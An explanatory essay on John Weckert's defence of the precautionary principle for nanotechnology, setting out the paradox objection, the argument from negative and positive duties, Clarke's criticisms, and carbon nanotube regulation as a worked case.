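# John Weckert's defence of the precautionary principle for emerging technologies

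## What the precautionary principle says and why Weckert took it up

John Weckert, an Australian philosopher of computing and technology, has argued since 2006 that the precautionary principle is coherent and can guide action if it is stated carefully. The principle is a family of rules sharing the idea that a threat of serious harm can justify protective action before anyone has scientifically proven the harm. Weckert and Moor (2006) first made the case in *The precautionary principle in nanotechnology*. *In Defense of the Precautionary Principle* (Weckert, 2012) repeats it and makes the condition explicit, describing the principle as a useful guide "if formulated and applied carefully".

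In everyday terms, the precautionary principle says "better safe than sorry". Much of its appeal comes from past failures of regulation. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of asbestos, whose danger regulators disregarded because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The principle first appeared in Sweden and West Germany in the late 1960s and then spread through Europe. Steve Clarke's *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* (2009) reports that the European Parliament referred to it in 27 resolutions between 1992 and 1999. Clarke, then a philosopher at Oxford, is a critic of the principle and of Weckert's defence of it in particular.

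Other opponents call the principle paralysing, vague or unscientific. *In defence of the precautionary principle* (Weckert, 2010) discusses in most depth the charge that the principle contradicts itself, because precautions can also do harm.

Weckert came to the precautionary principle from computing. In 1985 he took a doctorate in philosophy at Melbourne and a diploma in computer science at La Trobe University, and from 1986 he taught computing at Charles Sturt University in New South Wales. Several of his early papers are about expert systems, AI programs that apply a specialist's rules to particular cases, and how librarians might use them. He later became professor of computer ethics at Charles Sturt and founded the journal *NanoEthics*, first published in 2007. In 2019 the International Association for Computing and Philosophy gave him its Covey Award for senior scholars (Charles Sturt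 University, 2019).

His co-author James Moor was professor of philosophy at Dartmouth College in the United States, where Weckert spent the first months of 2004 as a visitor. Moor thought that the basic job of computer ethics was to find where policies are missing, clear up the confused concepts that get in the way, and then write and justify new policies. *Policies for a ‘nanosociety’* discusses how well that approach applies to nanotechnology. The 2006 paper takes a somewhat similar approach, in that Weckert and Moor clarify the principle before they defend it.

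### What people feared from nanotechnology

The US National Science Foundation's definition of nanotechnology, reproduced by Nanotechnology Now, covers work at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) on structures that have new properties because of their size. Charles Sturt University's *Small things, big problems?* (2000) defines it more plainly as building materials and machines from atoms.

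Far more people worked on nanomaterials than on nanomachines. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* describes hundreds of companies and universities working on nanomaterials, and a US government spending about $1.4 billion a year on nanoscale research. Only a tiny group was designing nanomachines, using calculations and computer models of devices that did not exist and perhaps never would.

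The fears divided the same way, and for materials the fear was poisoning. The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, warned that titanium dioxide may be harmless in ordinary particles but toxic in nanoparticles. Regulators usually limit toxic substances by weight, and the group pointed out that such a limit is little use if the harm depends on a particle's size, shape and surface chemistry.

The worry about machines was that they would copy themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler had imagined robots so small that nobody could assemble them by hand, so they would have to assemble each other. Ball explains in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* that these "nanobots" would build more nanobots from carbon atoms plucked out of their surroundings, and that the carbon might come from sugar, wood or human beings. One nanobot could do very little damage, but if it and all its copies kept copying themselves,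 thirty rounds of doubling would produce about a billion. People called the result of unchecked copying "grey goo".

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this worry to a wide public in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He wrote of the power of "destructive self-replication" in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and called on researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. People were still alarmed in September 2003, when Moore told a meeting of US government agencies about a newspaper journalist who had rung her for background on nanotechnology (Moore 2003, *New Technologies*). The journalist had read Joy's article and seen British headlines about Prince Charles and a crusade against "grey goo" science.

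Weckert had spoken on the subject at a public forum in Sydney in November 2000, seven months after Joy's article. His own worries were mostly about computers. Much smaller and faster ones would make surveillance and data mining easier, and they might one day behave so much like people that somebody would have to decide whether they had moral rights. Weckert then answered Joy in *Lilliputian Computer Ethics*, arguing that nanotechnology promised a good deal for medicine and the environment and that a halt to research "may be extravagant", but that the risks were worrying enough that people should examine which controls they could justify.

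That answer rules out both a general halt and carrying on regardless, but it leaves open when a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated justifies a control. The precautionary principle is the obvious candidate for settling this. Weckert and Moor tested it on three cases: nanoparticles, grey goo, and the threat to privacy from nanoelectronics. The first two were public concerns, and the third was closer to Weckert's own field.

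No usable probabilities existed for any of the three. Nanoparticles had undergone a few toxicity tests, with large gaps between them. The Swiss ethics committee EKAH (2007) published an expert opinion that favoured prohibitions in some cases and milder measures in others, depending partly on whether the particles were free or fixed in a material. The measures were all temporary, and new findings could overturn them.

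The risk of grey goo was even harder to estimate, because nobody had built a self-copying nanobot and so there were no accidents to count. Industry and Nobel laureates dismissed the idea as technically impossible, and the ETC Group complained that in doing so they overlooked the toxicity of particles already in production. Treder (2003), in *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology*, still listed destructive, self-copying robots among the technology's possible dangers. This dispute was about whether grey goo could happen at all, so it gave no estimate of how often it might. The harm to privacy would depend on what governments and firms chose to do with devices that were not yet on sale.

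### Three wordings of the principle

The best-known versions of the principle date from the 1990s, and the three that Clarke compares differ greatly in what they require.

The first is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which came out of the 1992 United Nations Conference on Environment and Development. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle does not require anybody to act, and a government may still postpone a measure for other reasons, such as that it costs too much for what it would achieve.

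The final declaration of the first European "Seas at Risk" conference, in 1994, goes much further. Under it, if the worst case for an activity is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about its safety is sufficient to stop it. The sentence doesn't mention the cost of the precaution or the benefits of the activity.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe met in 1998 to define the precautionary principle and produced the Wingspread Statement. The Wingspread Statement says that people should take precautions against an activity that threatens health or the environment even if science has not yet settled every link between cause and effect. The proponent of the activity, not the public, bears the burden of proof. A less often quoted part requires an open and democratic process that includes those whom the decision may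 affect and examines the full range of alternatives, including doing nothing.

Suppose a company wants to sell a cleaning spray containing a new nanoparticle, and one early study suggests that the particle might scar the lungs. Somebody proposes a cheap safeguard, such as masks for the factory's workers. Under the Rio wording, a regulator cannot reject the proposal merely because the study is preliminary. Under the Seas at Risk wording, if widespread lung damage counts as serious enough, the spray stays off the market as long as any doubt remains, even if it would prevent infections in hospitals. Under the Wingspread wording, the company must provide evidence, and the outcome depends almost entirely on how much evidence is enough.

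Rio is the standard example of a weak version of the principle, one that only forbids using lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone protective measures. Seas at Risk is a strong version, which requires people to stop an activity if it might cause serious enough harm, whatever its benefits. Clarke thinks Wingspread can be read either way. It is weak if the company need only show that the spray's potential benefits exceed its potential costs, and strong if the company must show that the spray carries no risk of serious harm. Many versions between these two are possible.

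According to *Precautions & nature*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, no reasonable person could object to the weakest versions of the precautionary principle, while the strongest would require a fundamental rethinking of regulatory policy. A defence of the weak form might therefore succeed but change very little. Clarke counts Weckert and Moor among the philosophers who look for a single core formulation that keeps the guiding idea and stands up to the critics.

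### Cost-benefit analysis, risk and uncertainty

The rival method is cost-benefit analysis, which means choosing the policy with the best balance of benefits over costs, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a cyclist owns a $500 bicycle, a lock costs $60, and thieves take one in five unlocked bicycles and one in twenty-five locked bicycles each year. The expected loss over a year is 0.2 × $500, or $100, without the lock and 0.04 × $500, or $20, with it. The lock saves $80 on average and costs $60, so the cyclist should buy it.

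Weak versions of the principle are compatible with cost-benefit analysis. On Clarke's reading, the main purpose of the Rio wording is to stop analysts from leaving a danger out of the calculation just because the science is incomplete. Strong versions are incompatible with cost-benefit analysis because they let the possible harm decide the matter without weighing anything against it.

The cyclist can do the sum only because there are figures for theft. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people have reliable evidence for the probabilities of the outcomes, from uncertainty, where they don't. Throwing a fair die is a case of risk, since each of the six outcomes has a one in six chance. Clarke's example of uncertainty is the afterlife, which people can imagine in many forms without any basis for calling one more likely than another. A more everyday example is whether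 a friendship will survive going into business together, where people know the possible outcomes but have no reliable way to give their probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a further category, ignorance, for situations in which people cannot even list the possible outcomes. Some of the more distant speculation about nanotechnology probably belongs in this category.

Defenders of the precautionary principle sometimes use Knight's distinction to avoid a conflict with cost-benefit analysis, which they apply to risk while reserving precaution for uncertainty. Clarke rejects this division because most real decisions involve both risk and uncertainty, so both methods would apply to the same cases. A general choosing a strategy has some rational basis for judging its chances but also knows that war is full of surprises, and an insurer writing a car policy is in much the same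 position.

He is right about the mixture, and nanoparticles are a good example, since at least some tests had been done by 2007. But those tests did not necessarily make cost-benefit analysis useful. An analyst could have assigned a probability to widespread disease and based a recommendation on it, but that probability would have reflected little besides the analyst's temperament. A precautionary rule, if a coherent one exists, would be useful in this kind of case.

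### Weckert's papers in order of date

- 2001: Weckert (2001), in *IT Research and Development*, asks whether anyone should control research in computing, and in AI especially.
- 2006: Weckert and Moor defend the precautionary principle with nanotechnology as the test case, in a paper that Allhoff, Lin and colleagues (2007), in *Nanoethics*, reprinted alongside Joy's article.
- 2010: Weckert takes up the charge of self-contradiction in a paper for an engineering conference in Wollongong.
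- 2012: Weckert restates the defence in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*.
- 2016: Weckert, Rodriguez Valdes and Soltanzadeh (2016), in *A problem with societal desirability as a component of responsible research*, examine the argument "If we don't do it, others will".

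## Does the principle contradict itself? Weckert and Moor's answer

Precautions can do harm too. A safety test delays a medicine, and an evacuation displaces the people it protects. A strong version of the precautionary principle therefore seems to forbid the precaution as well as the activity it guards against. This is called the precautionary paradox, and Clarke regards it as the most serious objection to strong versions. Weak versions avoid it because they never require anyone to stop an activity.

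Weckert and Moor laid the paradox out in five steps, which Clarke reproduces. In slightly simpler words they are:

1. An action might have a bad effect.
2. The remedy is not to do the action, which prevents the bad effect. This is the principle at work.
3. But suppose the action also has a good effect, because it removes some other harm.
4. Then the remedy prevents the good effect, and that other harm goes ahead.
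5. So if the principle applies to the action because the action causes harm, it should apply to the remedy too, because the remedy blocks something that would have removed harm.

Clarke gives the example of a new drug that a regulator keeps off the market until it has passed strict tests. Suppose the drug treats a disease that kills 500 people a month, and the tests take two years. The drug might destroy some patients' livers, so the principle requires the regulator to wait. But if the drug would have saved half of the people who die in those two years, waiting leads to 6,000 deaths. That is also a serious harm, so the principle requires the regulator not to wait as well, which makes it impossible to follow.

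In the five steps, the bad effect is only possible, while the good effect is assumed. In a real case nobody knows before the tests whether the drug works, so the 6,000 deaths are as uncertain as the liver damage. This uncertainty does not remove the contradiction, because the principle is meant to cover uncertain harms.

### Sunstein's version and Manson's

The drug case follows a version of the paradox from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which the precaution harms people by depriving them of a benefit. Sunstein writes in *Precautions & nature* that the strong principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates".

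The philosopher Neil Manson published a different version in 2002. As Turner and Hartzell explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004), he was criticising a rule he called the catastrophe principle, which requires a precaution whenever a catastrophe is even possible. Manson compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. A well-known reply to Pascal is that belief might be just as dangerous, because God might reward people who follow the evidence and punish those who believe in order to stay safe. Similarly, any precaution against a catastrophe could lead to a catastrophe of its own.

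Manson's example is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. If the United States applied it, the cuts might cause a global depression, chaos might follow, and a dictatorship might replace American democracy. Here the precaution causes a new harm, whereas holding back the drug only lets an existing one continue. Weckert and Moor's five steps describe only Sunstein's version, because the remedy in step 4 does harm solely by preventing something good.

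In practice, people rarely notice the problem. Clarke points out that the usual wordings apply to one proposed action at a time, so people meet the paradox only if they think to apply the principle to the precaution as well. Sunstein (2003) gives a psychological explanation. People judge dangers by how easily examples come to mind, which is one reason they worry a lot about air travel and little about heat waves. They also tend to look at a technology's harms and ignore its benefits. On this account, the principle seems to give an answer only because people consider only some of the effects. A defender therefore needs a reason to treat the harms of acting differently from the harms of holding back, and that reason must still hold when people consider both.

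The Swedish philosopher Per Sandin was optimistic that the paradox can be avoided, because people take precautions every day without running into it. In his example, which Clarke quotes, a hiker comes to a mountain stream and decides not to drink, or at least to boil the water, in case there is a dead reindeer upstream. Clarke replies that the hiker's mind may be tracking thirst unconsciously, and would produce a strong desire to drink if dehydration became a real danger. The hiker would then be weighing the risk of drinking against the risk of not drinking. Clarke admits that psychology has not settled this. Even if Sandin is right, his example doesn't show how to avoid the paradox.

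### The argument from duties

Weckert and Moor based their answer on a distinction from moral philosophy between negative duties not to cause harm and positive duties to do good or to relieve harm one did not cause. Negative duties are generally stronger. There are also intermediate duties, an idea taken from the philosopher Thomas Pogge, to avert harm that one's own past conduct may cause. Somebody who goes ahead with a dangerous action risks breaching a negative duty, while somebody who holds back a beneficial one normally breaches only a positive duty. When two applications of the principle conflict, the one that protects the negative duty should therefore take precedence.

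Clarke illustrates the three kinds of duty with the example of a drowning child. Anyone who could easily save her but walks on has done something terrible, though causing her to drown would be worse. If a man had earlier taken down a sign warning of deep water, which the child might have read, his duty to pull her out would be stronger than a passer-by's, because she would be in danger partly because of what he did. His duty is positive in that it requires him to act, and negative in that it follows from his duty not to harm her.

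A regulator that releases the drug too early might poison patients, which is like causing the child to drown. If it holds the drug back, people die of a disease it did not cause, which is more like walking past. The ranking therefore supports finishing the tests. The regulator would have an intermediate duty if, say, the disease were a side effect of a medicine it had approved earlier. It would then owe the patients more than a stranger would, and the case for early release would be stronger, but on Weckert and Moor's ranking the case against poisoning anyone would still be stronger.

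If the argument works, it also answers Sunstein's psychological point. A regulator could look at every effect of the drug and of the delay and still have a moral reason to give more weight to the harms of acting. On this argument, the principle applies to its own precautions too, but its application to the drug takes priority.

### Clarke's objections

Clarke agrees that the ranking settles some conflicts, but it cannot settle conflicts between duties of the same kind, and he thinks the Kyoto case is one of these. Americans' emissions contribute to climate change, so the US government has an intermediate duty to comply with the treaty. But the hardship of complying might cause massive unrest, and the government is partly responsible for the social conditions that would lead its citizens to react that way, so it also has an intermediate duty not to comply. Clarke suggests that Weckert and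 Moor overlooked this case because they set up the paradox in Sunstein's form.

His labels are open to dispute. Americans are still emitting carbon, so the duty to cut emissions looks like an ordinary negative duty. But enforcing a treaty that ruins people's livelihoods also looks like causing harm, so the duty to avoid that would be negative too, and the government would still have two duties of the same kind.

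A better reply is that the slide from emission cuts to dictatorship is too far-fetched to trigger any sensible principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar reply by the economist Alan Randall, who thinks Sunstein's paradox depends on the unstated assumptions that any risk at all triggers the principle and that acting and not acting are typically about equally dangerous. But most wordings of the principle mention severe dangers, and in past cases of late regulation one option was usually much more dangerous than the other. Randall's reply resolves many supposed paradoxes without any theory of duties, but not the case of the drug, where people may die either way and neither danger is far-fetched.

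It also doesn't resolve the Chernobyl case. After the nuclear accident, the authorities relocated 270,000 people because of the radiation, and the move caused psychological harm. Clarke mentions this example of Sunstein's only in a note, but it is a harder test of the ranking than Kyoto. Relocating people harmed them directly, so a negative duty counted against it. Leaving them would have exposed them to radiation from a reactor that the state had built, so the duty to get them out was intermediate. On a strict reading of the ranking, the state should have left them there however strong the radiation was, and hardly anyone would accept that.

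Weckert and Moor credit Pogge with the view that intermediate duties are weaker than negative ones. Clarke checked the passage they quote and found that Pogge ranks intermediate duties above positive ones but does not compare them with negative duties. The correction matters for Chernobyl because, without that comparison, the ranking does not settle the case, which is better than settling it wrongly. It does not affect the drug case, where a negative duty conflicts with a positive one.

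Even there, the negative duty does not always take priority. Clarke imagines an innocent civilian who wanders in while somebody is defusing a bomb, tries to help, and is about to set it off. The only way to stop him is to knock him unconscious with a rock. Throwing the rock seems right, even though it harms an innocent person and not throwing it would merely fail to save others. Pogge would not object, because he takes care, as Clarke notes, to deny that negative and intermediate duties always come before positive ones.

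The example is a little too easy, because the bomb would presumably kill the civilian as well, so the rock leaves him better off. The drug example can make the same point without this problem. Suppose the worst that anyone seriously fears from the drug is a rash. The rash would still be a harm done and the 6,000 deaths harms not prevented, but no sensible regulator would wait two years for that reason, so the size of the harms must matter too. Weckert and Moor can accept this, since they hold only that negative duties are *generally* stronger. But their ranking doesn't specify how many lives saved would justify one ruined liver, so somebody has to decide.

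This leads to Clarke's remaining objection. Much of the appeal of the argument from duties was its simple test of finding the negative duty and following it. Once other things count too, officials have to make what he calls a "delicate and possibly controversial moral judgment" before they can apply the principle, and it no longer gives them clear guidance.

He is right about that, but it is an objection to the principle's usefulness, not its consistency. Someone who comes across a car accident on the way to meet a friend as promised has two conflicting duties, but nobody concludes that the duty to keep promises contradicts itself. If the precautionary principle gives people a strong reason against an action rather than an absolute ban on it, it can apply to both sides of a decision without contradiction. Cost-benefit analysis also involves disputed judgements. Clarke acknowledges in a note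 that critics have attacked it for putting a price on human life.

Avoiding the contradiction in this way, however, means that the principle is no longer a strong version, because large enough benefits can override its verdicts. It is closer to the weak versions, which Clarke thinks add nothing to cost-benefit analysis. He prefers Stephen Gardiner's solution to the paradox, which is to choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome, though he thinks it works in only a narrow range of cases.

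Weckert probably knew of these objections before the paper was published, since Clarke thanks him and Moor in it for their comments. The following year, at the Wollongong conference, Weckert argued that the principle is not paradoxical. His abstract again puts the problem in Sunstein's form, in which a precaution may do harm by stopping a beneficial action. It mentions neither Clarke nor precautions that do harm directly. In the abstract of the 2012 article, Weckert grants that people can never be sure they have acted in the best way to reduce a future harm, and holds that the principle ought morally to be applied "in certain cases". A principle limited to certain cases need not apply to every precaution, so the paradox would arise less often, but a government facing another Chernobyl would still need to know which cases those are.

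### Does a ban cause harm or only fail to prevent it?

Clarke accepts the argument's premise that, in standard cases, a precaution that withholds a benefit breaches only a positive duty. That is reasonable for a company deciding whether to sell its own drug. Selling the drug may poison people, while withholding it only fails to help them. But the precautionary principle is mostly a rule for governments, and a government that bans a drug is in a different position. The argument that follows adds to Clarke's case and is not one he makes.

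Suppose a swimmer is on her way to the drowning child when a police officer holds her back. The officer did not put the child in the water, but he has done more than walk past, because he stopped a rescue that would have happened without him. A regulator who bans a drug does much the same thing. The company wants to sell the drug, patients want to take it, and the regulator threatens to punish the company if it goes ahead. If the drug works, some patients die who would have lived if the regulator had done nothing. The comparison is even closer when the regulator withdraws a drug that is already keeping people alive.

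If the regulator instead permits the drug and it destroys people's livers, the regulator has only failed to stop the company that made and sold it. That looks like a breach of a positive duty to protect the public. So for a regulator the labels may be reversed, with the ban as the harm done and the permission as the harm not prevented. The ranking would then favour letting the drug onto the market, which is the opposite of what Weckert and Moor's argument needs.

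A defender could answer that approving a drug is more than standing by, since doctors prescribe it because the regulator has called it safe. Turner and Hartzell go further and consider whether even failing to regulate an activity might count as contributing to it. But anyone who accepts that can hardly deny that an outright ban contributes to the deaths of people who needed the drug. Both duties are then negative, and the regulator faces the same dilemma as the US government in the Kyoto case.

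The philosopher Stephen John offers Weckert and Moor more support. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that governments have an institutional duty not to harm the population, which overrides their weaker duty to do good. A regulatory decision that leads to harm is therefore worse than one that leads to lost benefits. This supports the ranking only if deaths for want of a banned cure count as lost benefits, which is the point in dispute. Pogge's own work suggests that they may not. In *Responsibilities for poverty-related ill health*, Pogge (2002) observes that people who impose social rules tend to give more moral weight to harms they inflict through those rules than to similar harms they fail to prevent. He was writing about health equity, not drug bans, but a ban is a rule that a government imposes, so the resulting deaths look more like harms it inflicts than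 harms it fails to prevent.

The police officer may have a good reason to hold the woman back. Perhaps he cannot tell whether she can swim, or whether she would drag the child under. It is then reasonable to stop her for a moment to find out, but less reasonable the longer he takes. Similarly, delaying a drug briefly to test it is easier to justify than banning it permanently, and patients who will die within months have a better claim to an untested medicine than healthy people have to an untested face cream. These verdicts seem right, but they depend on how long the delay is and what people stand to lose by it, and have little to do with the difference between negative and positive duties.

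The argument from duties is most convincing, then, when the decision-maker would also be the one doing the dangerous thing, such as a firm deciding whether to sell a new nanoparticle or a laboratory deciding whether to build a machine that copies itself. A government using the argument to justify a ban would first have to show that the ban does not itself harm the people who would have benefited.

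## Is the principle paralysing, vague or redundant?

The precautionary principle could be consistent and still be useless. Weckert wrote in 2012 that it is both a "normative ideal", a standard people ought to live up to, and a "pragmatic guide", and he gave more weight to its role as a guide. Critics reply that it forbids far too much, is too vague to follow, or adds nothing to cost-benefit analysis.

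Weckert's defence depends on his condition that people formulate and apply the principle carefully. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, describes how philosophers have turned the old criticisms into requirements for a sound version. Such a version must avoid the paradox, recommend precautions that are effective and in proportion to the danger, and take account of the downsides of precaution.

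### Does the principle forbid everything?

Read literally, the rule "avoid any action that might do severe damage" forbids almost everything anybody does. Driving to work might kill a cyclist, and opening a restaurant might poison forty people.

Paralysis is a different fault from self-contradiction, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sunstein uses "paralysis" for the contradiction. Somebody could remove the contradiction by declaring that the rule covers only actions and that holding back never counts as one. A regulator with an untested drug would then have a consistent instruction to wait. But the same instruction would apply to every other drug and to opening the restaurant, so neither could ever go ahead.

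The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm argued in 2002 that the principle is paralysing. O'Mathúna (2011) reports in *Taking a precautionary approach to nanotechnology* that, on their reading, the principle would lead to bans on pregnancy and apple pie, because both carry some risk. Their more serious example was genetically modified plants. People knew least about the dangers of these plants before anyone had grown one, so the principle would have stopped the first experiments, and nobody would have found out whether the fears were justified.

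O'Mathúna calls the apple pie argument a caricature. Munthe credits Sandin with the general form of this reply, that the principle has many possible readings and the critics' arguments count against only some of them. Harris and Holm criticised a demanding version, which required measures that effectively prevent the harm, such as a ban, even when the harm is unlikely. They described this version as fairly weak, but the Rio Declaration requires only cost-effective measures, and the Wingspread Statement does not require a precaution to be a ban.

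The plant example can also be answered. A laboratory experiment could do much less damage than a field trial, and a field trial much less than planting the crop across a country. Under a version of the principle that applies only above some level of possible damage, the laboratory work can go ahead, and its results can inform the decision about the field trial.

Harris and Holm's argument succeeds against some real proposals. The ETC Group called for a global moratorium that covered the use of synthetic nanoparticles in laboratories, which would have stopped the tests toxicologists need to find out whether nanoparticles are poisonous. Weckert had already rejected a general halt to nanotechnology, so the argument does not apply to his position. But he and other defenders of the principle can avoid paralysis only by setting thresholds, and they then have to explain where those thresholds should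 be.

Sandin proposed a version of the principle without explicit thresholds, under which people should do what a cautious agent would do in the circumstances. Cautious people drive to work and open restaurants, so this version is not paralysing. But officials who disagree about a new material will probably also disagree about what a cautious person would do with it.

### How much harm, how much evidence, which remedy?

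Clarke accepts that a vague idea may be useful to a protest movement, because people with different aims can all support it. But officials need to understand a policy in the same way to agree on how to implement it.

Manson's 2002 paper offers a template for making the principle precise. As Turner and Hartzell explain, he thinks every version has the same three parts. A damage condition specifies the harm, a knowledge condition specifies how well people must understand the link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy specifies what to do. Manson's catastrophe principle sets the damage condition at catastrophe and the knowledge condition at bare possibility, so it is easily triggered. Turner and Hartzell complain that the Wingspread Statement leaves all three parts vague. Its "precautionary measures", for example, could mean giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing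 its size, or arranging in advance to repair it.

Carbon nanotubes are a good test of the template. They are tiny cylinders of carbon, and The Synergist (2017) distinguishes tubes with a single wall, 1 to 3 nanometres across, from tubes with several walls, 10 to 200 nanometres across. In 2008 manufacturers produced about 500 tons of them. O'Mathúna's discussion supplies something for each part of the template:

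- **Damage:** the main fear was mesothelioma, a rare cancer that people associate with asbestos. Patients usually do badly, and symptoms may appear only 30 to 40 years after persistent exposure.
- **Knowledge:** a 2009 review found no data on human exposure, but it did find 21 studies on animals and tissue, most of which showed significant damage. Nanotubes also resemble asbestos fibres in shape, and some animals exposed to them had developed mesothelioma.
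- **Remedy:** engineering controls to keep nanotubes out of the air that workers breathe, protective equipment and more research, with stricter or looser measures as results came in.

None of this requires a ban. It also differs from what conventional risk assessment recommended at the time. Reviewers judged the data available up to June 2010 too uncertain for "any regulatory decision-making". A regulator who relied only on that judgement would have had no grounds for requiring a mask. O'Mathúna instead treats the uncertainty as one factor a regulator should consider.

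Turner and Hartzell doubt that the principle can generally be made this precise. If regulators act on the slightest hint of harm, the principle applies to everything, but if they demand good evidence, it no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was invented for. They conclude that making the principle more precise always makes it less plausible. Their argument is convincing against a single threshold for all cases, but the evidence can reasonably be weaker when the possible harm is greater or the precaution is cheaper. Twenty-one laboratory studies are enough to justify ventilating a factory, though they might not justify closing it.

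Martin Peterson, another critic, objects that a principle has no content unless it gives a precise instruction for every input of information. Randall replies in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Peterson is asking a principle to be a rule. "Drive carefully" guides drivers without giving a speed, and lawmakers turn it into speed limits. Weckert claims only that the principle is a useful guide, so this much vagueness doesn't undermine his claim. But the principle isn't enough to produce specific rules, and in the nanotube case toxicology supplied most of what was needed.

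### What later evidence showed about nanotubes

Evidence since 2011 has supported part of the fear. In *Some Nanomaterials and Some Fibres* (2017), IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, found sufficient evidence that one multi-walled type, MWCNT-7, causes cancer in laboratory animals, but inadequate evidence in humans. It therefore classed MWCNT-7 as possibly carcinogenic to humans and all other nanotubes as not classifiable. This was still the position in 2025, when Ahmed, Naiki-Ito and colleagues called the cancer risk of multi-walled tubes "not well defined" in *A Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of Thick Rigid and Thin Flexible*.

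The European Union has gone further, and since 1 May 2026 has classified multi-walled tubes at least 30 nanometres thick and 5 micrometres long as presumed human carcinogens when inhaled, according to the NIA, a nanotechnology trade association. The European Commission based this on a 2022 opinion from the EU chemicals agency's risk committee, as set out in its *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 19 June 2024. Companies and others contested the science, but the Commission found their evidence too weak to cast doubt on it. Suppliers must label the tubes as hazardous, but the classification does not itself ban them. The NIA supports the classification and has asked that any further restriction cover only fibres under 100 micrometres long, which it considers most relevant to inhalation.

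These findings support the modest remedy, exposure controls. Workers who first handled nanotubes in 2008 might not fall ill until about 2040, so a regulator who waited for proof in humans would have repeated the mistake made with asbestos. A ban on all nanotubes in 2011 would have covered many types that nobody has yet shown to cause cancer. Exposure controls protected workers from the dangerous types without anyone having to know which those were.

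### Clarke's dilemma

Clarke would probably approve of the controls but deny that a special principle is needed to recommend them. He argues that defenders must choose between a weak version, which adds nothing to cost-benefit analysis done properly, and a strong version, which leads to the paradox.

Sunstein goes further and calls weak versions trivial because he thinks everybody already complies with them, but not everybody does. Clarke himself refers to people who want conclusive evidence of a harm before considering it, and opponents of regulation have often used a lack of proof as an argument for doing nothing. Both positions conflict with weak versions of the principle.

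Clarke can accept this and still say that a correction to bad cost-benefit analysis is not an alternative to good cost-benefit analysis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel answers this objection by reading the weak version as a constraint on decision methods, which excludes any method that leads to inaction whenever the facts are uncertain. Cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so the constraint counts against using it where nobody has them. This gives the weak version a distinct role, but leaves open which method to use instead.

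### Gardiner's maximin

Stephen Gardiner proposes maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The example below applies it to a firm that wants to sell a coating made with nanotubes. The points are invented, and higher is better.

| Policy | If the tubes are harmless | If the tubes cause cancer | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell without controls | 10 | −100 | −100 |
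| Sell with exposure controls | 8 | −10 | −10 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin selects the ban, because 0 is the best figure in the last column. It compares whole policies, including the precaution, so it gives a definite answer and avoids the paradox. It also needs no probabilities. But it gives no weight to the 8 points that the controls would probably gain if cancer is unlikely. The economist John Harsanyi made this objection with the example of a choice between a dull, badly paid job in New York and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, which might crash, so maximin recommends staying in New York.

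Gardiner agrees that this would be absurd, and restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions. He takes the first three from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. The decision-makers do not know the probabilities of the outcomes, or have good reason to distrust them.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The policies that maximin rejects have outcomes that people can hardly accept.
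4. The outcomes are realistic.

The job example fails the second condition because people care a lot about getting a better job. The choice between controls and a ban may fail it too, if the coating is valuable. If the ban is excluded, the choice between controls and no controls fits the condition much better. Going without controls gains at most 2 points and risks losing 90, so the controls are the maximin choice.

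Cost-benefit analysis often recommends controls too. On the invented figures, controls have the best expected result whenever the probability of cancer is between about 2 and 44 per cent. An analyst would need to know only that the probability falls in that range. This supports Clarke, because rough knowledge is much more common than exact knowledge. A separate precautionary principle makes a difference only when nobody can defend even a rough range.

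Greg Bognar thinks the principle is unnecessary even then. He would give every outcome the same probability and choose the policy with the best expected result. He says this agrees with Gardiner's principle wherever that applies and also works elsewhere. But his method gives cancer a 50 per cent chance only because nobody knows the real probability. In the table, that figure would change the decision from controls to a ban, by a single point.

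Clarke's own objection is that Gardiner's conditions exclude many of the disputes in which people invoke precaution. Supporters of genetically modified crops say they could give the world a secure food supply. Opponents reply that the crops are unlikely to achieve this and that there are other ways to do so, not that they care little about the goal. Gardiner interprets these replies as arguments that the second condition holds, which Clarke finds highly implausible.

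Gardiner has a better case here than Clarke allows, because the second condition concerns the extra gain from taking the risk. If farmers could feed everyone without modified crops, the crops would add little, however much people care about food. The opponents' other argument, that the crops are unlikely to bring food security, is harder to fit with the principle. It is a judgement of probability, and the first condition holds only when such judgements are missing or untrustworthy. So Clarke is right that the principle covers fewer cases than its supporters want, though perhaps not for the reason he gives.

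Weckert appears to take a position between the two sides of Clarke's dilemma. He holds that people ought morally to apply the principle in certain cases, which is more than the Rio wording requires. Limiting it to certain cases also distinguishes his view from the Seas at Risk wording. The argument from duties suggests the same middle position, because it gives a strong reason against causing harm but allows large enough benefits to outweigh that reason. Clarke treats maximin as Gardiner's separate proposal, and Weckert's abstract does not mention it.

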